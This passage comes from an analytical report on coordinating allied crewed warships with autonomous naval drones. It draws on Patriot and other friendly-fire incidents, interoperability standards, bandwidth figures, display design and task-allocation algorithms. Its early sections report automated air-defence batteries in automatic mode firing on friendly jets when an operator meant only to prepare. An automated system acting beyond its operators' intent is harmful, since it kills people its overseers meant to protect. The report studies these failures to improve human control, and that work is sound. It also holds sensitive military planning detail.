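After the loss of the Tornado, commanders let Patriot batteries stay in automatic mode but required them to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, a Patriot battery still shot down Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot returning to his carrier in an F/A-18. White had named the Patriots as a top concern in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003).

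The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile. The centre then ordered two launches, and the pilot, White, was killed.

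Hawley gives a different account, in which the radars had produced a false missile track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found White's jet. The two accounts of the order are compatible if the launch order in Central Command's summary was this one. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley considered unfair, but Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody.

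The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This stopped the accidents. No more ballistic missiles came, but in Hawley's view the withdrawal effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission.

H and M could most easily repeat what happened with the safeguard in 2003, when an order to get ready had a different effect from the one the officer expected because of a setting on someone else's machine. M should make sure that only an attack order can cause an attack, whatever mode the boats are in, and should tell H which mode that is. M would also find it harder to recover from a mistake than Patriot crews did. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes that those crews had physical access to the system and could disable it after an error, whereas M's staff could not walk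 over to a boat five miles away to disable it.

### Why a rare error was enough

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30 days during which Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If an identification check mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriots, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. H's gunners would face similar odds if 200 friendly vehicles passed near them during the night and only 15 attack craft came.

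The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, but found that the encrypted form of identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It wanted the military to fix IFF, create safe corridors for returning aircraft and give operators more control. The Army added satellite radios to connect battalions with the headquarters that authorised engagements, and improved the software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

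More human control helps only if the humans are good at it. In 2007, Hawley quoted Army investigators who considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not go as planned. Corridors seem the better investment for the strait because they work even when the gunner is tired and the transponder has failed.

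### Kuwait and other cases

On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). Press reports soon pointed to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who had fired three missiles, though many people had assumed that ground-based missiles were responsible. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that an Iranian drone had just killed six American troops at a Kuwaiti port and that Kuwaiti forces were on edge.

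Central Command declined to confirm these details at the time. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that in September, Congressional Research Service data listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses. It is still unclear why the identification failed.

New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* connects the incident with the dispute over fully automated weapons. But if the press reports are right, a human pilot made the mistake, so the case is evidence about how allies identify each other's aircraft, not about autonomy. It still suggests that H should not rely on human crews as a last check, especially just after an attack has killed people.

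Identification can also fail within one service under one admiral. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two jets from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, hitting one, whose two aviators ejected, and narrowly missing the other. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps involving USS Truman* (Mishra, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigators blamed, among other things, a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a problem that a single commander for H and M would not have fixed.

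An older case shows why version numbers matter. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. According to GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, the F-15s were supposed to be the first aircraft into the area each day, to check that it was clear. The helicopters were already there, with their transponders set to a code meant for flights outside the area. The two services were in effect working from different versions of the same rules, and a radar aircraft that was supposed to control the traffic did not correct the mismatch.

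The most recent loss happened in a setting much like H and M's. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near Oman while US forces were defending merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary finding was that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", but it is unclear whether anything hit the jet, and the full investigation continues (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). An uncrewed boat reportedly rescued the pilot. An unnamed American official described near misses of this kind as common there, because aircraft have to get close to incoming drones and missiles and "it's hard to tell what's what" (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16*).

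M's force does have one advantage over the Tornado, because its vehicles can check their IFF more often. After that accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a controller after take-off, instead of relying on the ground test. A busy pilot might do this once per flight, but M's vehicles could do it with one of H's frigates every five minutes all night. Any vehicle that failed to reply could go to the waiting area before a gunner had to decide what it was.

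## What each side must tell the other

A correct IFF reply shows H's gunner that a boat belongs to M, but not where the boat is going or whether it will deal with the attack craft behind it. H has to know both before moving a frigate, and M needs similar information about the frigates. But every item they share takes up radio time and attention, and some items are secret. The two staffs can keep the list of shared items short by starting from the decisions each commander has to make and including only information that could change one of those decisions.

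### Eight items

H mostly has to decide whether to fire at a vessel, where to put the frigates, when to turn them, and whom to call when one of M's boats does something odd. Eight items of information cover these decisions.

| Item | What H uses it for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Deciding whether to fire | H's gunner shoots at one of M's boats |
| Position, and when the boat measured it | Finding safe water to turn or fire in | H avoids the place where a boat was a minute ago |
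| Health, such as fuel, ammunition and faults | Deciding whether to count on a boat | H relies on a reserved boat that has run out of ammunition |
| Current task | Spotting gaps in the defence | Two vessels search the same water and nobody searches the rest |
| Next intended action | Timing a turn | A boat and a frigate turn into each other |
| Governing authority | Knowing whom to call | H argues with M about a boat that M's government has recalled |
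| Limits | Predicting whether a boat will fire | H leaves an attack craft to a boat that may not attack it |
| Confidence | Deciding whether to check first | H treats a guess as a sighting |

Each vehicle needs its own identifying number, which must stay with it all night. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing 290 people, because its crew took the airliner for a fighter. Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, that the controllers thought the airliner was descending towards them. It was climbing. One explanation is that the ships' data link had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have got that aircraft's data instead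 of the airliner's.

Human forces are less used to exchanging the next intended action, because one captain can ask another. For a boat, this could be its planned course for the next 60 seconds (1,200 metres at 20 metres a second), plus any event that would change it. When ten of M's boats turned north together, H would have known from this information that they were going to inspect something. H should treat the announced course as a forecast, since a boat that had to keep to it couldn't swerve to avoid a ferry.

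M's boats can supply this item more easily than H's frigates can. The boats already store their plans as data, but a frigate's next turn may be known only to its captain. The frigate's equipment can send its position and speed automatically, but an officer has to enter the turn by hand. A button for "turning left in 30 seconds" would give a boat time to move 600 metres out of the way.

Limits and governing authority rarely change, so the boats don't need to repeat them in full. A boat can send the version number of its limits, and H's computer can look up the rest in a copy the staffs loaded before sailing.

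### What the existing standards cover

H and M don't have to invent all the formats, because four existing standards each cover part of what they need. The NATO editions below are the ones listed in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's August 2026 catalogue of NATO standards in force.

| Standard | What it carries | What it leaves out | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Positions and identities of friendly units, tracks of other aircraft and ships, and some orders | Most of a machine's plans and coded limits | Edition 9, April 2024 |
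| STANAG 4586 | Control of uncrewed aircraft and their sensors and weapons, and the data they collect | Boats, and the question of who should have control | Edition 4, April 2017 |
| Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) | Commands and situation reports between vehicles, sensors and software | Radios, encoding and hardware | Version 2.5, January 2026 |
| C2SIM | Orders and reports that both command systems and simulations can process | Radios, and any extension for naval operations | Edition 1, March 2023 |

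Link 16 is an encrypted radio network that many allied warships and combat aircraft use, so H's frigates probably have it. Many small drones don't have it, so M's headquarters might have to pass on their reports. The catalogue also lists a standard for sending the positions of friendly forces to units that are about to fire, which would be especially useful to H's gunner.

STANAG 4586, a NATO standard, covers sharing control of an uncrewed aircraft as well as its data. NATO drafted five levels of sharing for the standard's third edition. At level 1, an ally receives the aircraft's sensor data indirectly, and at level 2, directly from the aircraft. Level 3 covers the cameras and other payload, level 4 the aircraft in flight, and level 5 launch and recovery. From level 3 up, an ally's permission can be limited to monitoring. Three navies have controlled one another's vehicles in exercises,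 but H only needs to monitor at level 4, which leaves M's authority intact.

NATO's *STANAG 4586 (ED. 3), Standardization Agreement* (2012) states that compliance with it "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", because the agreement does not cover the operators' skill or the plan for using the aircraft. Manufacturers can also add private messages for functions specific to one vehicle, and an ally's control station may not be able to read them. The U.S. Army lists such messages beside the standard ones in the specifications for its drone fleet from about 2006 to 2024.

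UCI began as a standard for uncrewed aircraft and now extends to land, sea, space and cyberspace, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)*. The US Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) lets each program adopt only the messages it needs. This keeps small systems simple, but H's and M's systems could both comply and still share no message for limits.

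C2SIM would be most useful before the convoy sails. The staffs could write M's order once, run it in a simulation and then send the same order to the boats, if the boats' software can read it. NATO's edition comes with an extension for land operations, so the staffs would have to add naval terms themselves.

### Which layer to standardise

Engineers divide communication into layers, so no single standard covers everything from the radio signal to the meaning of an order. A transport layer moves data between computers regardless of its content. A message layer above it defines which items a message contains. Engineers can replace either layer without changing the other.

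In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, a War on the Rocks article, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) argue that the Pentagon should find one layer on which everybody agrees and leave industry free to innovate above and below it. For autonomous systems, they propose a common layer for messages and tasking. They complain that each US service follows its own framework, so the services' machines might be unable to communicate when defending Taiwan. They cite two precedents: the USB connector, which replaced a jumble of computer ports within a few years of 1996, and the internet, which standardised transport. Yamada and Schaefer both work for companies that sell autonomy to the military, and they declare this interest.

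A common format saves a lot of work. If five forces each keep their own format, engineers have to maintain translators for ten pairs. With a common format, they need at most five, one for each force. But the comparison with the internet is weaker than it looks, because transport is easier to agree on than tasking. A film and a bank statement can travel in the same way, but forces that share a tasking format have to settle what counts as accepting or refusing a task, and two navies may have good reasons to differ about that.

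The US Air Force is standardising several layers. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture covers the boundary between a vehicle and the software that makes its decisions. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, this lets engineers move software between vehicles in hours rather than months. In the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the officer in charge of buying fighters argues that verifying the architecture with several partners proves the service is not tied to one supplier. A slide from the same center shows this architecture beside others for platforms and weapons, and lists UCI version 3.0 separately for messages.

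The boundary inside the vehicle matters a great deal to whoever buys M's boats, but very little to H, who only receives what the boats send. For two forces under separate authorities, the message layer is the most important one to agree on, because each side can then keep its own vehicles, software and suppliers. Yamada and Schaefer are right to that extent. H and M also need at least one radio link and one encoding in common. UCI leaves both choices open, so two forces could comply with it fully and still be unable to exchange messages.

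NATO and its partners take a broader approach called Federated Mission Networking, in which countries agree on packages of technical standards and procedures. The Multinational Capability Development Campaign's *Multinational Multi-Domain Command and Control Interoperability* (2024), a study by 20 countries and organisations, recommends that every country have at least one package's core services, including secure voice and video calls, e-mail, chat and web browsing. These would connect H's staff with M's staff well, but they aren't designed to carry position reports from 200 vehicles.

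### When "hostile" means two things

*Technology and Trust* (Posey and Stenzel, 2024), an article by an American and a German officer, points out that data become useful only when people assign meaning to them. Two systems can exchange a word without error while their owners understand it differently, so the multinational study separates technical compatibility from common procedures and terminology.

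Suppose M's software marks a vessel as "hostile" if its shape matches a known type of enemy attack craft. H's staff use "hostile" for a craft that has ignored a warning and come within a mile, and H's rules of engagement allow them to fire on such a craft. At night, an enemy craft breaks down half a mile from a frigate, and its crew radio M's headquarters to surrender. M's software still sends "hostile" because the craft's shape still matches. The message arrives intact with a valid signature, and H's computer displays the label beside the correct vessel. H's gunner concludes that the craft has ignored a warning, and may unlawfully kill people who have surrendered.

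Military allies can already misunderstand each other when they use the same word differently. In the radio code of American aircrews, a "bandit" is an identified enemy, while a "hostile" is one they are also cleared to fire on. An ally who uses "hostile" in its everyday sense could lead a pilot to believe that clearance has been given.

The staffs can avoid the problem by replacing the word "hostile" with four facts: the type of vessel, what it has done, who observed it and who may fire on it. Naming the observer matters because a report can return to its source. If H's system passes M's "hostile" back to M, M's software may count it as a second sighting and raise its confidence, although only one camera saw the craft. The Patriot batteries of April 2003 reinforced one another's mistake in a similar way. If each observation has its own number, the software can count it only once.

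A numerical confidence score can also be misleading. A score of 0.9 should mean that about 90 of every 100 vessels with that score are what the software reported. M's engineers may have checked this in waters with few fishing boats, and the share could be much lower in the strait.

Even "altitude" is ambiguous, because one system may measure it from sea level and another from the ground. If one of M's aircraft flies 900 feet above a 700-foot headland, it is 1,600 feet above the sea, inside the altitude block for H's helicopters. Its own software, measuring from the ground, would still show it below M's 1,000-foot ceiling.

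The multinational study recommends semantic reference models, which are shared descriptions of terms and how they relate. These help, but a staff can still misread a definition. The two staffs could also separately label the same 20 recorded vessels and discuss every difference. That would take an afternoon and would probably reveal most of the dangerous misunderstandings.

### Reporting everything or only changes

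The simplest plan is for every vehicle to send all eight items every two seconds. If each report takes 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits, M's 200 vehicles need

200 × 4,000 ÷ 2 = 400,000 bits a second,

or 400 kilobits a second. Addresses, encryption and a signature might add 150 bytes to each report, which would bring the total to 520. A home internet connection could carry this easily, but a Link 16 network typically carries between about 30 and 115 kilobits a second, shared among all its users. M would need a faster radio network or much shorter messages.

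If the vehicles report only changes, and each does so every 20 seconds on average, the load falls to 40 kilobits a second before overhead. But changes come in bursts. When the attack begins, all 200 vehicles may get new tasks within a second and produce 800 kilobits of reports. A network that carries only 40 kilobits a second would need 20 seconds to clear them, so the report that H most needs could take 20 seconds to arrive. An attack craft at 40 knots covers about 400 metres in that time.

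With full reporting, H's staff can miss an important change among routine ones. They would receive 100 reports a second, and the one about a reserved boat's jammed gun would look much like the rest. Constant transmission also makes the vehicles easier for an enemy to find.

When boats report only changes, H cannot tell a boat with no news from one that has just sunk, because both send nothing. H also depends on M's engineers to decide in advance what counts as a change. They might set the fuel warning at 20 per cent, when H would want to know about any reserved boat below 40.

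Combining full reporting with reporting only changes works better than using either alone. Each vehicle could send a 50-byte signal every ten seconds with its identity, position and a code for "no change". For 200 vehicles, these signals take 8 kilobits a second. Adding the reports of changes brings the total to 48 kilobits a second, about an eighth of the load of full reporting. If three signals in a row fail to arrive, H's computer marks the vehicle as missing, although by then a boat may be 600 metres from its last reported position.

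For urgent news, such as a new task or a jammed gun, the boat could send a 50-byte summary first and the details later. If all 200 vehicles did this at once, the network would carry the summaries in less than two seconds. Between reports, H's computer can move each boat's marker along its announced course on the map, and the boat can send a correction whenever it is more than 50 metres from its marker. This keeps the map reasonably accurate while the network works, but after an outage the two staffs may still have conflicting pictures of the situation.

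### What allies keep from each other

M's government may be willing to tell H where the boats are but not how far their cameras can see. Posey and Stenzel expect that national caveats will force some data through "gates" between allies, while other data flow freely. If an officer at the gate takes 30 seconds to approve each report, a boat travels 600 metres before H sees its position. The governments should decide before the convoy sails which of the eight items H may have, so that computers can release them automatically.

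The multinational study recommends access rules based on attributes. The sender's computer labels each item with its secrecy level and the countries that may see it. Before showing the item, the receiving system checks the reader's nationality, clearance and post. H's watch officer could then see the boats' limits, while a liaison officer from a third country would see only the boats' identities and positions. NATO already has standards for writing such labels and attaching them to data. But the system still depends on someone verifying each reader's clearance. If nobody has done this for H's replacement watch officer by Thursday, that officer may be unable to see much of the map that night.

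The study also predicts that this approach would require fewer separate networks and pass information between them faster. That seems plausible, but the study is a list of recommendations and reports no trials.

Removing secret information from a message can be dangerous. If M's computer deletes a boat's limits and sends the rest of the message, H's display may show a blank, which an officer may take to mean that the boat has no limits. The message needs different codes for "none", "unknown" and "withheld". H can then call M's liaison officer about a withheld limit, or assume that the boat won't fire.

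When allies keep their sources secret, they are more likely to count one sighting twice. M might report an attack craft behind an island without revealing that a satellite found it. If H has the same satellite picture from another ally, H may wrongly conclude that two sensors agree. The allies could give each original observation a random number and include it in every report based on that observation. H could then tell from matching numbers that the reports share a source, without being told what the source is.

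### What H should see

Two hundred vehicles with eight items each would put 1,600 items on H's screen. The multinational study's standard for any command system is how well it helps people do their work, and such a screen would fail that standard.

Puscas describes three levels of awareness that a display should support: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means for the mission, and projecting what will happen next. For the ten boats that turned north, H's screen should show their positions on the map, a warning that the convoy's left side now has less protection, and a line for each boat's planned course. An officer who sees only their positions has to work out the rest while doing other things.

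Most of the time, H needs only the map, with M's vehicles marked as friendly and each marker fading as its last report gets older. The screen should interrupt H only when H has something to decide, for instance when a boat is about to cross a frigate's path, a reserved boat has a fault, or an attack craft is so close to a fishing boat that M's boats will hold fire. Fuel levels and software versions can be one click away.

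Puscas cites specialists who think that simplifying a display often hides a system's complexity without reducing it. If the screen shows only "attack craft, 0.9", H can't tell that the software was never trained on the local type of fishing boat. One researcher Puscas interviewed wants systems to be able to tell the operator "I do not know". M's boats should be able to report a vessel as unidentified, and H's screen should keep that label, even if a guess would look more helpful.

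Puscas also wants people to be able to observe an autonomous system, predict its behaviour and influence it. Influence has to work differently for H than for M. H's screen should have buttons only for what the authority table allows, such as sending the ten reserved boats across or aborting an attack near H's ships. H's staff would be tempted to use a general "move here" button to give orders they have no right to give. US Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, but H's officers don't operate M's boats. The two staffs therefore have to agree on this screen themselves, and H's officers have to practise with it.

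Even a good screen won't keep people alert for a whole night. Puscas notes that the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice when it fails. British military researchers have suggested giving operators things to search for to keep them engaged. Every ten minutes, H's watch officer could find the ten reserved boats on the map and confirm by radio with M's staff that both screens show them in the same place.

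## Asking the other side to do a task

At 02:30 H's watch officer notices on the map that nobody is searching the bay behind an island that the convoy will pass at 03:10. M has aircraft nearby, but H may give M's force only two orders, one to stop attacks near the frigates and one to bring the ten reserved boats across. H therefore has to ask M to search the bay, early enough to do something else if M refuses.

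### From request to result

Unlike an order, a request does not oblige its receiver to act. H's requests stay requests even if a common superior has told M to support H, because M decides how to give that support. People can usually tell an order from a request by who is speaking, but software has only the message, and M's vehicles already accept a few messages signed with H's key. If requests and orders look alike, an aircraft might leave its post to search the bay before anyone on M's staff has agreed. The format needs a field that marks a message as a request, and a vehicle that receives a request should forward it to M's headquarters without acting on it.

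| Stage | Message | What H can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Request | H: search the bay for attack craft, because the convoy passes at 03:10. Stay 500 metres from the fishing pier. Answer by 02:50, result by 03:05. | Nothing yet |
| Receipt | M's computer: message complete | M's staff can read the request |
| Acceptance | M: two aircraft will search from 02:52, unless missiles threaten the convoy | The search, except in that case |
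| Progress | M: half the bay searched at 02:58, on time | H's own helicopter can stay on deck |
| Completion | M: bay searched by 03:04, except one inlet under low cloud. Two fishing boats found. | A clear bay, apart from the inlet |
| Withdrawal, at any time before completion | Either side: search cancelled, with the time and the reason | Nothing, so H needs another way to search |

H should include the purpose in the request because M may know a better way to achieve it. For example, one of M's boats may already have a view into the bay. H also needs to describe the place more carefully than it would to another person. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) gives the example of a soldier who tells robots to watch a shed in the back, when the robots may not have mapped any shed yet. Newer software can match such a phrase to a camera image, but there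 may be two sheds, or two islands, so H should also send coordinates.

H sets deadlines of 02:50 for M's answer and 03:05 for the search result. If M refuses, the 15 minutes between them give H's helicopter just enough time to take off and search the bay. If M hasn't answered by 02:50, H treats the silence as a refusal, launches the helicopter and withdraws the request so that three aircraft don't meet over the bay.

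When M refuses, the reason determines what H does next. If the aircraft are busy until 03:00, H can ask again then. If they are low on fuel, H can ask for different ones. If M's government has closed the waters around the bay to its aircraft, H can stop asking. Half a dozen standard reasons would cover most cases, including one for when the actual reason is secret.

When M accepts the task, it commits to doing it unless a stated exception applies. M might have to break a promise that had no exceptions, but ten exceptions would leave the promise worth very little to H. If the exception applies, M has to tell H at once, since H has kept the helicopter on deck because of M's promise.

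Software could answer some requests for M's watch officer. It could accept any request to look at something if an aircraft within three miles has half an hour's fuel and no other task, and pass the rest to a person. That would save most of the three minutes that an unplanned request took in the earlier example. Requests that might lead to an attack should always go to M's staff, because M keeps engagement authority.

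### How soldiers ask for aircraft

An infantry battalion that needs an air strike is in much the same position as H, since the aircraft often belong to another service. The US Army and Air Force deal with this partly by exchanging people. A small party of airmen lives with the army unit, and its senior member, the air liaison officer, tells the battalion's commander what aircraft can and can't do before anybody asks for a strike. The Army keeps its own liaison team at the air operations centre, where it explains what the ground commanders want.

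The request goes on a standard form. It has spaces for the target, the location, the time, the desired result (destroy, neutralise or harass) and the person who will guide the aircraft in. It also has a space for the reason if somebody disapproves the request.

If the battalion can foresee the need, its request goes up through brigade and division, which rank it against others, and then into the daily flying schedule. In an emergency, the air party directly radios the centre that controls air support. The air parties at brigade and division listen in and may object, and their silence counts as consent. The centre then sends aircraft that are already waiting in the air, or diverts some from a less urgent target. When they arrive, a trained controller reads the pilot a briefing in a fixed order, the pilot repeats back the location and restrictions, and the controller either clears the attack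 or calls it off.

H and M can adopt most of this. A fixed form and a direct line that bypasses the headquarters in between suit software even better than they suit people. Exchanging liaison officers is also worth keeping, because M's officer can stop H from making a hopeless request. Reading back the location needs to change, because repeating H's coordinates shows only that the message arrived intact. It would be better for the aircraft to send back a chart or an image with the spot marked, so that H can see whether it is the right island.

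The rule about silence shouldn't apply to M's answer. Relying on brigade's silence is fairly safe, because brigade doesn't have to send the aircraft. If M doesn't answer, M may have agreed, but someone may also be jamming the radio.

Speech is too slow for tasking large numbers of aircraft. A controller who needs a minute to brief each pilot can easily handle two jets, but would need half an hour to brief 30 of M's aircraft.

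### The daily air tasking order

The air tasking order covers 24 hours of flying. In US practice, work on it starts about three days ahead, so the headquarters works on several days' orders at once. The joint force commander sets the objectives and decides what share of the flights each job should get. Planners collect targets and requests from all the services and rank them in one list. They match the targets with weapons and aircraft, set the timing, and publish an order that gives each mission a number, a time, a task and its radio frequencies. On the day, another team runs the flying and redirects aircraft as conditions change. Analysts then assess the results for later orders.

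The method is good at coordinating timing. Refuelling aircraft, escorts and bombers from different bases can all arrive at the same place at 04:10, and everybody can see which requests were turned down in favour of which others. Its weakness is that much of the information behind a plan may be two or three days old when the aircraft take off. Air forces make up for this by keeping some aircraft in the air or on alert without an assigned target.

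For a convoy that sails on Thursday, H would have to put in requests on Monday. Software can cut the time needed to match aircraft to requests and publish the schedule to minutes, as the planning trial at the US air base suggested, but somebody still has to decide whether protecting a slow tanker matters more than searching a bay. H and M could settle such priorities once, the evening before. M's computers could then rebuild the flying schedule every ten minutes during the passage without further approval, as long as they leave the next ten minutes unchanged so that H's staff can rely on that part of the schedule. M might schedule 130 of the 160 aircraft and hold back 30 for unforeseen requests, though 30 is a guess and holding aircraft back leaves fewer on the flanks.

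### The contract net protocol

Once M has accepted a request, some vehicle has to carry it out. M's staff could choose one, but the vehicles can also work it out among themselves. A well-known method comes from Reid Smith, a researcher at a Canadian defence laboratory. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, modelled it on the way firms bid for contracts. Applied to the bay, it works like this:

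1. A computer at M's headquarters acts as manager and announces the task. The announcement contains a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline for bids.
2. Each vehicle that meets the conditions ranks the task against others it has heard about. When it is idle, it bids on the one it ranks highest.
3. The manager ranks the bids as they come in. It can award the task as soon as one is good enough, or wait for the deadline.
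4. The winner does the task and sends interim and final reports. It may also split the task and announce the parts, in which case it becomes a manager itself.
5. The manager can end the contract at any time, which also ends any contracts the winner has made with others.

The conditions in the announcement save radio time by limiting how many vehicles bid. Bids from all 200 of M's vehicles would hold up a slow network for 20 seconds, just as the burst of reports does at the start of an attack. If only aircraft within three miles that carry an infrared camera can bid, perhaps six will answer, and their bids will take 0.6 seconds.

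Smith also planned for cases where no vehicle bids. The manager can ask for immediate answers, and a vehicle then replies that it is busy, that it doesn't qualify or that it has ranked the task too low. If all of them are busy, the manager waits and announces the task again, and if none qualifies, it can loosen the conditions. When most vehicles are busy, the idle ones can instead announce that they are free. The manager can also offer a task to one vehicle, which either accepts or gives a reason for refusing. Smith kept this refusal separate from a signal that the message had arrived garbled, much as H's table separates receipt from acceptance.

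The protocol assumes that everyone is working on the same problem. Smith tested it on a simulated network of sensors and processors that mapped road traffic. Their preferences differed, since the processors did best with sensors spread over a wide area and the sensors did best with a processor close by, but none of them could gain by misleading another. Bids are binding, but the protocol doesn't check whether they are true. In a footnote, Smith warned against ranking tasks by a single priority number, since that assumes that all bidders agree on what is important. That assumption holds among M's vehicles, because M sets their priorities, but not between H and M, which answer to separate authorities.

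The 1980 version also made each computer finish its current job before starting the next. At sea, that could leave an urgent task waiting behind a trivial one. Smith was still looking for rules on when to interrupt a job, so M's staff would have to write their own. For example, a boat might have to stop inspecting a drifting net when a tanker calls for help.

### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

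The contract net needs a manager for each task. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) removed the manager in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. In their bundle algorithm, each vehicle claims several tasks at once and then compares claims with its neighbours.

1. Each vehicle keeps a list of the tasks it has claimed, which is its bundle. For every task, it also records the highest bid it knows of and the bidder.
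2. It calculates what each remaining task would add to its score. If its present route p scores S(p), its bid for a task is the largest possible value of S(p with the task added) − S(p), trying the task at each point along the route. Suppose a boat's route scores 10. With the new task at the start it would score 13, and with the task at the end 15, so the boat bids 5.
3. Among the tasks on which it can beat the highest known bid, it claims the one with its largest bid. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it can't win anything more.
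4. Neighbouring vehicles exchange their records of bids and winners, with times attached so that old news doesn't replace new.
5. A vehicle that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it claimed later, because it calculated those bids for a route that included the lost one.
6. The vehicles go back to the second step and continue until nothing changes.

If adding one task never makes another more valuable, no two vehicles end up with the same task, even when they have different information about the situation. If they have the same information, the total score is also at least half of the best possible. On a fixed network, the number of rounds they need to agree is at most the number of tasks multiplied by the number of radio hops between the two vehicles furthest apart. With 20 tasks, four hops and half a second per round, that is at most 40 seconds. The vehicles usually agree sooner,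 but M should plan for the full 40 seconds if attack craft are two minutes away.

M's force often breaks the condition about value because its aircraft find things and its boats deal with them. Sending a boat to inspect a vessel is worth much more if an aircraft is watching the vessel's other side. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, extends the algorithm to tasks that depend on each other in this way. A vehicle can bid optimistically, assuming another vehicle will take the matching task, or pessimistically, only once another vehicle has taken it. With optimistic bidding, a boat may set out to inspect a vessel that no aircraft comes to watch. With pessimistic bidding, two vehicles may each wait for the other.

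The algorithm also compares scores that different vehicles have calculated, so they must all calculate them the same way. If one type of boat has software that doubles its scores, it will win tasks that others could do better. M can prevent this by giving every vehicle the same scoring rule, but nobody can do that for two forces whose owners want different things.

### Two groups and three requests

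Suppose H makes three requests at once. Request A is to inspect a barge drifting ahead of the convoy, B is to watch the bay, and C is to stay beside a slow tanker. M has two free groups of boats, and each can take one request. M's staff have scored how useful each group would be.

| | A: barge | B: bay | C: tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

An obvious method is to take the highest score first. Group 1 gets the barge for 8 points, which leaves group 2 with options worth 2 and 4. It takes the tanker for 4, and the total is 12. But if group 1 watches the bay for 6 and group 2 inspects the barge for 7, the total is 13. The bundle algorithm would also reach 12, because both groups bid on the barge, group 1 wins by 8 to 7, and group 2 moves on to the tanker.

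With all the scores in one place, a computer can find the 13 immediately, and standard methods can do it even for hundreds of groups. M should therefore let headquarters do the allocation while headquarters can reach the boats, and accept the bundle algorithm's small loss when it can't.

Suppose M reserves group 1 for the barge, perhaps because it has the better cameras and M's government wants evidence. Group 2's best remaining choice is the tanker, so the total can't exceed 12, one point less than without the reservation. The reservation may still be sensible. If M's staff have overrated group 2 and its true score on the barge is 5, sending it there would give only 11, and the reservation would be the best choice. By calculating this difference, M at least learns how much the cameras must be worth to justify the reservation.

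The larger difficulty is that these are M's scores. H may know that the slow tanker is carrying fuel for the whole convoy, and so would give group 2 a score of 9 for staying with it. With that change, the best plan scores 17. It sends group 1 to the barge, keeps group 2 with the tanker and leaves the bay unwatched. Neither algorithm can determine whether M's 4 or H's 9 is right. A common superior can decide, or H and M can agree on a list of priorities before they sail.

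Bidders with different goals also have reasons to bid falsely. Suppose group 2 belongs to a third country, whose commander suspects that the barge is mined and reports a score of 1 for it instead of 7. The best total from the reported scores is now 12, group 2 goes to the tanker, and the convoy loses a point so that one ally can avoid a dangerous job. False bids are hard to spot from the results because they sometimes help by accident. If the same commander had claimed a 9 for the barge, taking the highest score first would have produced the ideal allocation. H can also cheat by calling every request urgent.

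When bidders pay with money, an auction's designer can choose payment rules that make an honest bid each bidder's best choice. H and M have no equivalent of money, although a limit of, say, three urgent requests a night would make H think before using one. It is safest to hold auctions only inside M's force, where one commander sets the goals, and to send only requests and answers between the forces. Where two forces must compare scores, they should base them on distance, fuel and equipment, which can be checked against the logs afterwards.

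### Allied IMPACT in 2018

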